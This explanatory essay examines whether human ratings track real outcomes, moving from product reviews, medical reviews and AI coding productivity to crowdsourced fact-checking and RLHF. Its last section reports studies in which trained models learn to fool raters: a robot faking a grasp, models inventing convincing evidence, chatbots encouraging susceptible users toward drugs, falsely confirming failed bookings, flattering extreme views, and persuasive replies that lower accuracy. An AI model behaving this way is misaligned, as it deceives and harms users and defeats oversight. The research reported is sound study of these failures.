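In one study, Amazon ratings predicted which of two products would do better in tests only slightly more often than chance, even though shoppers can use a product before rating it. *Navigating by the stars* (2016), by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, compared average Amazon ratings with test scores from Consumer Reports, an American magazine that buys and tests products. It covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, air filters, bike helmets and smoke alarms. The product with the higher average rating also performed better in tests 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016).

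If ratings and test scores both follow a normal distribution, the chance that they put two products in the same order depends on their correlation, ρ:

chance of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A 57% chance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

The figure is low partly because most buyers have nothing to compare their purchase with. De Langhe pointed out that a fair test needs products side by side under the same conditions, whereas a parent usually owns one car seat and never sees how it performs in a crash. A smoke alarm that would fail in a fire can keep its five stars for years. Buyers rely instead on whatever cues they have, so of two products with equal test scores, the more expensive one or the one from a premium brand tends to get more stars.

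The same journal published several replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising because consumers differ in what they want and how they use ratings. They added that sources can be more useful in combination when they don't agree closely. They have a point about measurement, since Consumer Reports scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. If the errors in those scores are unrelated to the errors in the stars, the observed correlation equals the product of each measure's correlation with true quality. The stars' correlation with true quality would then be about 0.27 if the test scores' correlation were 0.8, and about 0.44 if it were only 0.5. Stars may therefore track quality better than the observed correlation suggests, but they would still be a weak guide unless the tests are poor.

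In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson objected that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality and that few shoppers consult Consumer Reports at all. Reviews do contain more than an average score, and a written complaint that a kettle leaks can be useful even if the star rating is not. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) responded in *Star Wars* that their main claim was that consumers trust the average rating much more than they should, even when it comes from few reviewers. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later replicated that finding.

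Resale prices provide one check that doesn't depend on Consumer Reports. Reliable products should keep more of their value, but Amazon ratings did not predict the prices of used products. People who prefer a stylish toaster to an efficient one aren't making a mistake, and their ratings can be good evidence of the toaster's value to them. Taste is a less convincing explanation when ratings of smoke alarms don't match their quality.

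### Reviews from the people it worked for

The average of a set of reviews can mislead even if every reviewer is right about her own case, because the people who decide to write reviews may not be typical. *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (de Barra, 2017) examines this problem in 1,675 Amazon reviews of two products that lower cholesterol, Benecol and CholestOff, and of the weight-loss drug orlistat. Some reviewers gave figures from before and after treatment, and de Barra compared their average change with the change in clinical trials.

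Users of Benecol reported an average drop in cholesterol of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 mg/dl in the trials. For orlistat, Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Don't believe the hype* reports a weight loss of about 14 kg in reviews and 7 kg in trials. For both reviews and trials, De Barra used the change from start to finish rather than the difference between treated and untreated patients, so both sets of figures include people who would have improved anyway or who benefited from a placebo effect.

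De Barra's explanation is that people who do well are keener to talk about it. The size of the distortion depends on how closely results and the urge to review go together:

average in reviews = true average + Cov(result, chance of reviewing) / average chance of reviewing

Suppose a third of orlistat users lose 17 kg and the rest lose 2 kg, for a true average of 7 kg. If the successful users are eight times as likely to write a review, the average loss reported in reviews will be 14 kg. This can happen even when every review is honest, and collecting more reviews won't correct it.

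Other differences may have widened the gap. Only 161 of the 908 cholesterol reviews gave usable figures for total cholesterol, and people may be more willing to report an impressive number. Reviewers might also have started with higher cholesterol, changed their diets at the same time or stuck with the product longer than trial patients did. The trials have biases too, as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis pointed out to Science News in *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*. But biases in published trials usually make treatments look too good, so correcting them would widen the gap.

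The effect matters because shoppers read reviews before choosing. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) argues that selective reporting helps explain how useless or harmful treatments, such as bloodletting, could keep a good reputation for centuries. Some patients recover after any treatment, and those who die can't report their results.

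A feed that surveys a random sample of its users avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on volunteered ratings, though the results still depend on who answers. Random sampling also doesn't correct the mistake of a reviewer who credits Benecol with a drop in cholesterol that came from giving up butter.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Time spent on a task is easier to observe than cholesterol, and people at work have good reason to notice it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programmers could tell how much time AI saved them. The researchers work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers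 randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

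The developers logged the time for each task themselves, so their own records contradicted their overall impression, which months of practice had barely changed. But they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Random assignment made the comparison possible, though only when the researchers analysed all the tasks together and adjusted for how hard each one was.

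On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could work without it if they thought it wouldn't help, but they mostly chose to use it. A company that tracked how often they opened the tool, or asked them whether it saved time, would have wrongly concluded that it did.

The study had only sixteen developers, and they knew their own projects unusually well, so AI had less to contribute. Self-reported times can also be wrong, although the researchers had screen recordings as well. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people, and current models are far more capable. The 19% slowdown therefore doesn't tell us how AI affects programmers today. The 39-point gap between the estimate and the measurement is more relevant to ratings, because even with a better tool, a developer can't see how long she would have taken without it.

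The developers might also have valued something other than speed. If AI made the work less tiring, a high rating for it would have been sincere and an accurate measure of its value. But they were asked about time and answered incorrectly.

### Which outcomes people can judge

One might expect ratings to track outcomes best where results are quick, visible and easy to attribute to what was rated. The table compares the cases on these three conditions.

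| What people judged | Was the result quick? | Could they see it when they rated? | Could they tell what caused it? | Did their judgements match the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus professor, by marks in calculus | Within the course | Partly | Partly | Moderately |
| Same professor, by later marks | No | No | Hardly | No, if anything the reverse |
| One physics class | Yes | Not before the test | Hardly | The reverse |
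| Doctors' care, by survival | No | No | No | No, if anything the reverse |
| Household products, by test scores | Varied | Varied | Only without a rival to compare | Weakly |
| AI coding tools, by time saved | Yes | Yes | No | The reverse |

The first two rows, on calculus professors, provide the fairest comparison because they have the same students, teachers and evaluations and differ only in the outcome. Ratings correlated positively with the outcome that students could partly see and negatively with the one they couldn't. Other comparisons between rows are much rougher because the studies measured satisfaction and success in different ways.

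Quick results don't ensure accurate judgments. The physics students learned whatever they were going to learn within an hour, and the developers finished most tasks in an afternoon, but both groups misjudged what had helped them. Being able to see the results isn't enough either, as the developers' logs show. To judge whether something helped, a person needs some idea of what would have happened without it, and everyday life rarely provides one. Bad tinned tuna is an exception because the eater remembers what good tuna tastes like.

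None of these studies covers a case that clearly meets all three conditions, so they are better evidence of where ratings fail than of how well they work in favourable circumstances. A user may be able to judge some aspects of a product but not others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a program can see at once if it crashes, but she may not know that it contains a security flaw, or that she would have finished sooner by writing it herself.

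## Whether crowds can rate truth accurately

The best evidence that ratings can track truth comes from studies of news, even though readers can rarely see for themselves whether a story is true and so might judge news as poorly as students judged their calculus professors. Most raters in these studies differed from the person who believed the salt video in two ways. Researchers asked them about accuracy or trust, not whether a story was worth their time. Researchers also decided who rated what, so a story's own audience didn't dominate its ratings.

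### Facebook's survey of news sources

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would let its users decide which news sources were broadly trusted. The Intercept (2018) reported that he wrote that the company wasn't comfortable deciding by itself and that asking outside experts "would likely not solve the objectivity problem". Facebook planned to ask people whether they were familiar with a source and how much they trusted it. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) describes how the psychologist David Rand began listing reasons this was a terrible idea, then realised he could test it.

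In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, the sources were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites that slant real events, and 18 fake news sites, and eight professional fact-checkers also rated them. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings. All but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake news site.

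That is far above the correlation of about 0.22 between Amazon stars and product tests, but the task was easier. In Walsh's *Crowdsourced ratings of online news quality may actually work*, Rand explains that the figure is so high because neither the public nor the fact-checkers trust fake or hyperpartisan sites. We can learn little from it about whether people can rank two mainstream newspapers, and nothing about whether a particular story is true.

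Much of the crowd's success came from people who distrusted the fake sites because they had never heard of them. Facebook intended to discard these people's answers. An example with invented figures, on a trust scale from one to five, shows the effect of discarding them.

| | Share of people who know it | Trust among those who know it | Trust among everyone else | Average, all raters | Average, Facebook's plan |
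|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlet | 90% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Fake news site | 5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Pennycook and Rand found that crowds became much worse at telling good sources from bad when people unfamiliar with a source were excluded from rating it. The few people who know a fake site are mostly those who seek it out, so a survey restricted to them mostly polls its believers. But including people who don't know a source penalises honest outlets that are new or serve a small audience. Rand suggested showing people a few sample articles before asking whether they trust an unfamiliar source.

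People might also lie to promote their own side if they know that their answers matter. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, told half of 984 participants that Facebook would receive the overall results so that it could show more people content from trusted sites. This half was as good as the other at telling mainstream sources from the rest, although its ratings were slightly more polarised. But the researchers had recruited the participants, whereas an organised group can flood a poll that lets anyone vote on any source.

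### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

A trusted newspaper can print a false story, and some posts don't come from a news publisher, so a feed also needs judgements of individual items. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used articles from Facebook, whose software had picked them out, for example because they were spreading widely or looked likely to be false. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them. Then 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article.

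Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see who had published an article, the averages from groups of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, and those from groups of 22 correlated at 0.66. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match professionals, at a cost of about 90 cents per article for ten raters.

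The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers' scores contains less random error than one fact-checker's score. If all fact-checkers are equally reliable, a fourth one's scores would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other three. A crowd of 22 therefore nearly matches one professional, even though its members looked nothing up and were often wrong individually.

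When a crowd of 26 rated two articles, only one of which most fact-checkers had called true, it rated that one higher 86% of the time. Adding more raters barely raised that figure. If raters' errors were independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, accuracy would keep rising towards 100% as the crowd grew. Some of the shortfall comes from articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed. But even where all three fact-checkers agreed, the crowd's accuracy levelled off at 90% to 92%, which suggests that some false headlines fool most people.

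### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Results were less encouraging in Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), *Moderating with the Mob*. Over 39 days, the researchers sent the most popular new articles from sites known for false stories to fact-checkers and to about 90 ordinary Americans, who all had to answer within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (2021), by team members Sanderson and Tucker, compares the study with Allen and colleagues'.

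| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sites | Popular articles from low-quality sites only |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the public read | Headline and opening lines | Full article |
| Crowd's verdicts that matched the fact-checkers' | 74% to 83%, in crowds of 26 | Under 63% |

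In Godel and colleagues' study, a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its agreement with fact-checkers to only 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the public's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

The last row of the table is only a rough comparison, because the two teams sorted articles into true and false differently. The choice of articles probably explains much of the gap. Sanderson and Tucker report that people judge news from mainstream sites significantly better than news from low-quality ones, and raters lose their most useful clue when every article comes from a low-quality site. Reading the full text may also have made raters less accurate, since it gives a dishonest writer more room to persuade.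 Sanderson and Tucker point out that people who invent stories are trying to fool the crowd, whereas nobody tries to fool visitors guessing an ox's weight at a country fair.

Freshness matters because raters of an old story may already have heard that it was false. But crowds can sometimes judge fresh claims accurately. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, found that online workers could accurately judge recent statements about COVID-19 when they had to provide evidence for their verdicts. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), crowds that did no research judged articles better than one journalist but not as well as two. Panels of 16 or more who had searched for evidence, or read what others had found, did better than three journalists. These results suggest that crowds judge fresh news badly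 mainly when they have no evidence beyond the story itself.

A feed has to rank the salt video under conditions closer to those in Godel and colleagues' study. The video is new, comes from a source with no reputation, and reaches people before any fact-check does. The feed's raters are also the people it chose to show the video to.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Averaging fails when most people are wrong, even if a minority knows the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that can identify the correct answer in such cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

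Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. Suppose also that people know these two percentages but not which one applies, and start out thinking that both are equally likely.

1. Someone inclined to say yes takes this as a sign that Philadelphia is the capital. The chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. She predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes.
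2. Someone inclined to say no puts the chance at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. He predicts that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% will say yes.
3. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.
4. Only 60% actually say yes. "No" gets 40% of the answers when people expected 27%, so the method selects "no".

Real answers followed this pattern. RetailWire reports that about a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, while the average prediction was 23%. Giving more weight to confident people would not have helped, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

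Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. Predicting events is harder. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students forecast American football games. The method got 51.4% right, compared with 53.9% for a simple majority. Among the students who did best on a football quiz, the method got 60.2% right and the majority 59.0%.

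McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, state that the method depends on more people choosing an answer when it is true than would choose it if it were false. The three invented cases below apply this condition to the question of whether table salt contains glass.

| Who has seen or heard what | Answer "glass" | Average prediction for "glass" | Method selects |
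|---|---|---|---|
| Most believe the video, but a fifth know better | 80% | 93% | no glass |
| Most believe the video, and the rest are guessing | 80% | 80% | neither |
| A small group believes a rumour that few others have heard | 10% | 4% | glass |

In the first case, believers expect 95% of people to agree with them. The people who know better expect 85% to be fooled, so the false answer gets a smaller share of the vote than predicted. In the second case, nobody knows what is in the box. The video would have persuaded the same 80% whether or not it was true, so accurate predictions match the vote exactly and add no information. In practice, small prediction errors would decide the result. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading.

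The third case is worse, because the method overturns a correct majority. The believers expect 15% of people to agree with them and everyone else expects 3%, so "glass" is surprisingly popular at 10%. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly wrong, but that people who know more than others are often aware of it. Believers in a conspiracy theory also think they know something most people don't, so a method that rewards minorities for expecting to be outnumbered may reward them too.

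### Notes that both camps find helpful

X (formerly Twitter) uses ratings to select corrections in Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed at least 84% favourable ratings to be selected. The rule's weakness soon became apparent. *Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking experiment reveals problems* (Mahadevan, 2021) describes a post claiming that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. Most Birdwatch users who rated notes supporting the claim found them helpful.

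Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The terms are:

- μ, how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u, how much more lenient this rater is than others
- i_n, how helpful the note is apart from everything else in the formula
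- f_u and f_n, the viewpoints of the rater and of the note, whose product is positive when they match and negative when they clash

The algorithm chooses the values that best reproduce all past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. People who tend to approve of the same notes get similar viewpoint values. X displays a note only if its score, i_n, is high enough.

Suppose μ is 0.4, raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. One note mocks a left-wing politician, and another gives a plain correction with a source. By chance, 80% of their raters are on the right.

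| Note | i_n | f_n | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Plain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The mocking note has the higher average rating, but the formula attributes most of its popularity to raters' viewpoints and gives the plain note a score three times as high.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes on representative samples of its users. People with different political affiliations found the selected notes helpful, and readers of a note became less likely to agree with the claims in the post it corrected. The effects were comparable to those of journalists' fact-checks. On Twitter, people who saw a note were significantly less likely to share the post. These results show that the notes persuade people, but the notes are accurate only if the posts they corrected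 were misleading.

More recent experiments also measure persuasion. In *Trust the crowd*, Phan Vu and Saling (2026) randomly assigned 102 people to see either crowdsourced or expert fact-checks of false posts on X. Both kinds reduced people's confidence in the falsehoods, and the researchers concluded that they were equally effective, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that users rate notes as more helpful when they cite unbiased sources, which is some indirect evidence that raters reward good sourcing.

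Speed is a more obvious weakness, because someone has to write a note and enough people from both camps have to rate it before it appears. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* points out that a falsehood can spread unchecked in the meantime. Suppose a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours. A note that appears after six hours can then reach at most half of all views, and one that appears after a day can reach only about 6%.

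Coverage depends on volunteers, who choose what to rate. In its first 45 weeks, the pilot produced 15,368 notes on 10,321 posts, or about 33 posts a day. By October 2024, users had written more than 1.28 million notes on over 738,000 posts, including notes that never scored high enough for X to display. Wojcik and colleagues cite research showing that volunteers tend to pick posts by their political opponents, so a false claim that annoys neither side may attract little attention.

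### Mistakes that both camps share

Agreement between political camps is good evidence that a note isn't partisan, but weaker evidence that it is true, because i_n reflects everything that appeals to both sides, including errors they share. Suppose a post recommends table salt, and a note warns that the salt contains glass. If three-quarters of raters in each camp believe the warning and approve of the note, its score in the example above is 0.35, higher than the plain correction's 0.30.

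The remaining quarter might include nurses and chemists who know the note is false. If they are spread evenly across the two camps, a formula that places raters on a single left–right scale treats their objections as noise.

People on the left and right could plausibly make the same mistake about the salt warning, since fear for one's family is not partisan and people on both sides distrust food companies. Allen and colleagues' related concern about political balance is that majorities could certify falsehoods about small groups such as ethnic minorities.

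The salt video would probably fare badly if someone answered it with a note linking to Morton's list of ingredients. The note is short, easy to check and offensive to neither camp, and a viewer who reads it no longer has to rely on the man's word. When raters lack such a source, asking them to predict one another's answers could still identify the correct answer, provided that some of them know the facts and realise that most people don't. If none of them knows what the salt contains, neither method can find the answer, and someone has to read the label or test the salt.

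## What AI models learn when trained on ratings

The crowds in those studies judged existing stories. When developers train a model on ratings, the ratings also shape what the model produces next, so the model can score well by producing what raters consistently overrate.

### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF that the company developed with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. About 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

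A robot trained on human ratings to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluator saw a flat picture and had no good way to judge depth. Training reinforced whatever movements led to approval, so the robot learned this behavior without anyone telling it to fool the evaluator. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

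Paul Christiano, one of the post's three authors, later described a more general version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, he contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. A company can try a thousand messages and count how many people each one persuades, but it has no comparable count of how many people ended up closer to the truth. Methods that work by trial and error will therefore improve persuasion faster. Christiano offered no experiment to support this forecast.

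### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a Python program to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

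Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used three automatic scores in their place:

- for question answering, a preference model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments (the task-specific score)
- also for question answering, a preference model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers (the general score)
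- for programming, whether a program passed the two simplest tests

The programming score imitated what raters did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. For question answering, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

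Raters approved more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column of the table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific score | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
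| Questions, general score | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific score, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Under Condorcet's assumptions, adding more raters with this error rate would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Raters tried at least as hard after training, but the outputs had become harder to judge. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including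 statistics. The programs became more tangled, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, raters found a fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but found none in the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Correctness then rose, and the false positive rate went up much less. Because the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed scores caused much of the problem.

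### A model that could not see the answer

The importance of these results depended on the claim that they came from normal practice, with nothing set up to produce misleading behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the work, and began by repeating the question-answering experiment with the original code. The score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

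Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the models received. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the code cut each one to 482. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the question, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge here, since it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full passages. The preference models that scored the answers received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

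When a model rarely has the information to answer correctly and the model scoring it cannot check its answers, it can improve its score mainly by arguing more persuasively. No developer would want to train a chatbot that answers questions about documents this way. The programming task had a milder version of this problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

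Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the three setups, question answering with the general score. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training on this general measure of human preference now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50%.

According to the critique, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators often lack full information too. This reply has some merit, since paid raters do judge summaries of reports they have no time to read. But the paper didn't mention the restriction, and withholding the passage from the model that has to answer is harder to defend than withholding it from the model that scores the answer.

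The critique also has gaps. Its summary attributes the entire conflict between score and accuracy to the missing text, but one of its own tests contradicts this. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the score rose. The new model or the reasoning step must therefore account for some of the difference. They also counted only a fall in accuracy as a failure, so a model whose score kept rising while its accuracy stayed flat would pass, even though Wen and colleagues reported something close to this. They did not re-run the programming task, the task-specific score or any of the human judgements.

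### What the critique leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they question how strongly the incentive affects standard training on paid annotators' ratings.

They also don't dispute that raters in the original study accepted many more wrong answers after training. The study still shows what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its scorer can determine the truth. Credence goods can create this situation even without a programming error, because a preference model trained on viewers' choices can't check what is inside a salt box. The language model may still have learned what salt contains from its earlier training, but RLHF won't reinforce the use of that information unless the scorer rewards it.

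The re-run shows that accuracy improves when both models have the passage, but not that the remaining errors are easy to spot. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and 20% of both its right and its wrong answers are convincing. Suppose also that training multiplies the odds of any trait the scorer rewards by 4.5, and that the scorer always rewards convincing answers but can reward correct ones only if it sees the passage.

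| Invented example | Correct answers | Wrong answers that are convincing | All answers that are wrong and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| After training, scorer without the passage | 50% | 53% | 26% |
| After training, scorer with the passage | 82% | 53% | 10% |

When the scorer has the passage, users see convincing errors no more often than before, and they get far more correct answers. But a wrong answer is as likely to convince them as when the scorer doesn't have the passage. The second column of figures corresponds to the false positive rate, which a rater needs to know when checking an answer that might be wrong. A scorer with the passage might also penalise invented quotations, which would lower the 53%. Finding out whether it does would require human judgements of the re-run model's errors, which nobody has collected.

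The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to how large it would be in commercial chatbots. The models tested were also small and are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they probably argue for them more persuasively.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Paid annotators rate answers to other people's questions, while users rate what a chatbot said to them. Companies are attracted to users' ratings because they are free and plentiful, but a chatbot also has more information about a user than about an annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied whether chatbots trained on user feedback learn to use that information to manipulate or deceive users. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the previous experiment.

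A language model simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those that got a thumbs-up, and less likely to give replies like those that got a thumbs-down. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated. The researchers created four kinds of conversation.

| What the simulated user wants | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
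|---|---|---|
| Support with a temptation, such as drug use or violence | Approval of giving in | Encourage it |
| A ticket, when the booking tool has failed out of sight | No mention of the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| An answer to a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

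The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been safety-trained and rarely encouraged harm at the start, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The booking conversations closely resemble Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages. A traveller who gave her rating at the check-in desk would not reward a false confirmation. For the same reason, some researchers propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

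Williams and colleagues also ran the temptation conversations with a mixed population of simulated users, since not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement. Most of these users rated sound advice highly, and a minority rated encouragement highly. The chatbot received background on each user that hinted at how independent or easily led they were. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage those users and advise the others properly. It also learned to do this when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

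The 98% did not protect the 2% because the chatbot did not have to treat everyone the same way. As in a personalised feed, each group's ratings shaped what that group received. Overall approval figures would hardly reveal this. If encouragement raised approval among the susceptible users from 20% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by 1.4 points, which a company would probably welcome. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

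As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training material. Harmful behaviour in the temptation conversations fell only a little, but the chatbot scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the remedy improved its apparent safety more than its conduct. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem. Chatbots trained on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and with 2% susceptible users the difference disappeared.

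The other remedy was to use a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This harm was harder for the second model to detect than a false confirmation, and it would be harder for a passenger to detect too.

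The main weakness of the study is that its designers decided what the simulated users would reward. The study shows that training produces models that find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues concede that the conversations about trying something harmful are unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed it. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with people, though the later critique weakens that evidence. The booking conversations need the fewest assumptions, since any user who can't see an error may be pleased to hear that there wasn't one.

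### Selecting replies that change people's minds

A much larger experiment did measure real people's reactions, though it optimised for changes of opinion instead of ratings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, participants stated how far they agreed with a position. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims the models had made. Its verdicts correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

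In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source chatbots, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Selecting among drafts was enough to produce this result without changing the chatbots' own training, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy.

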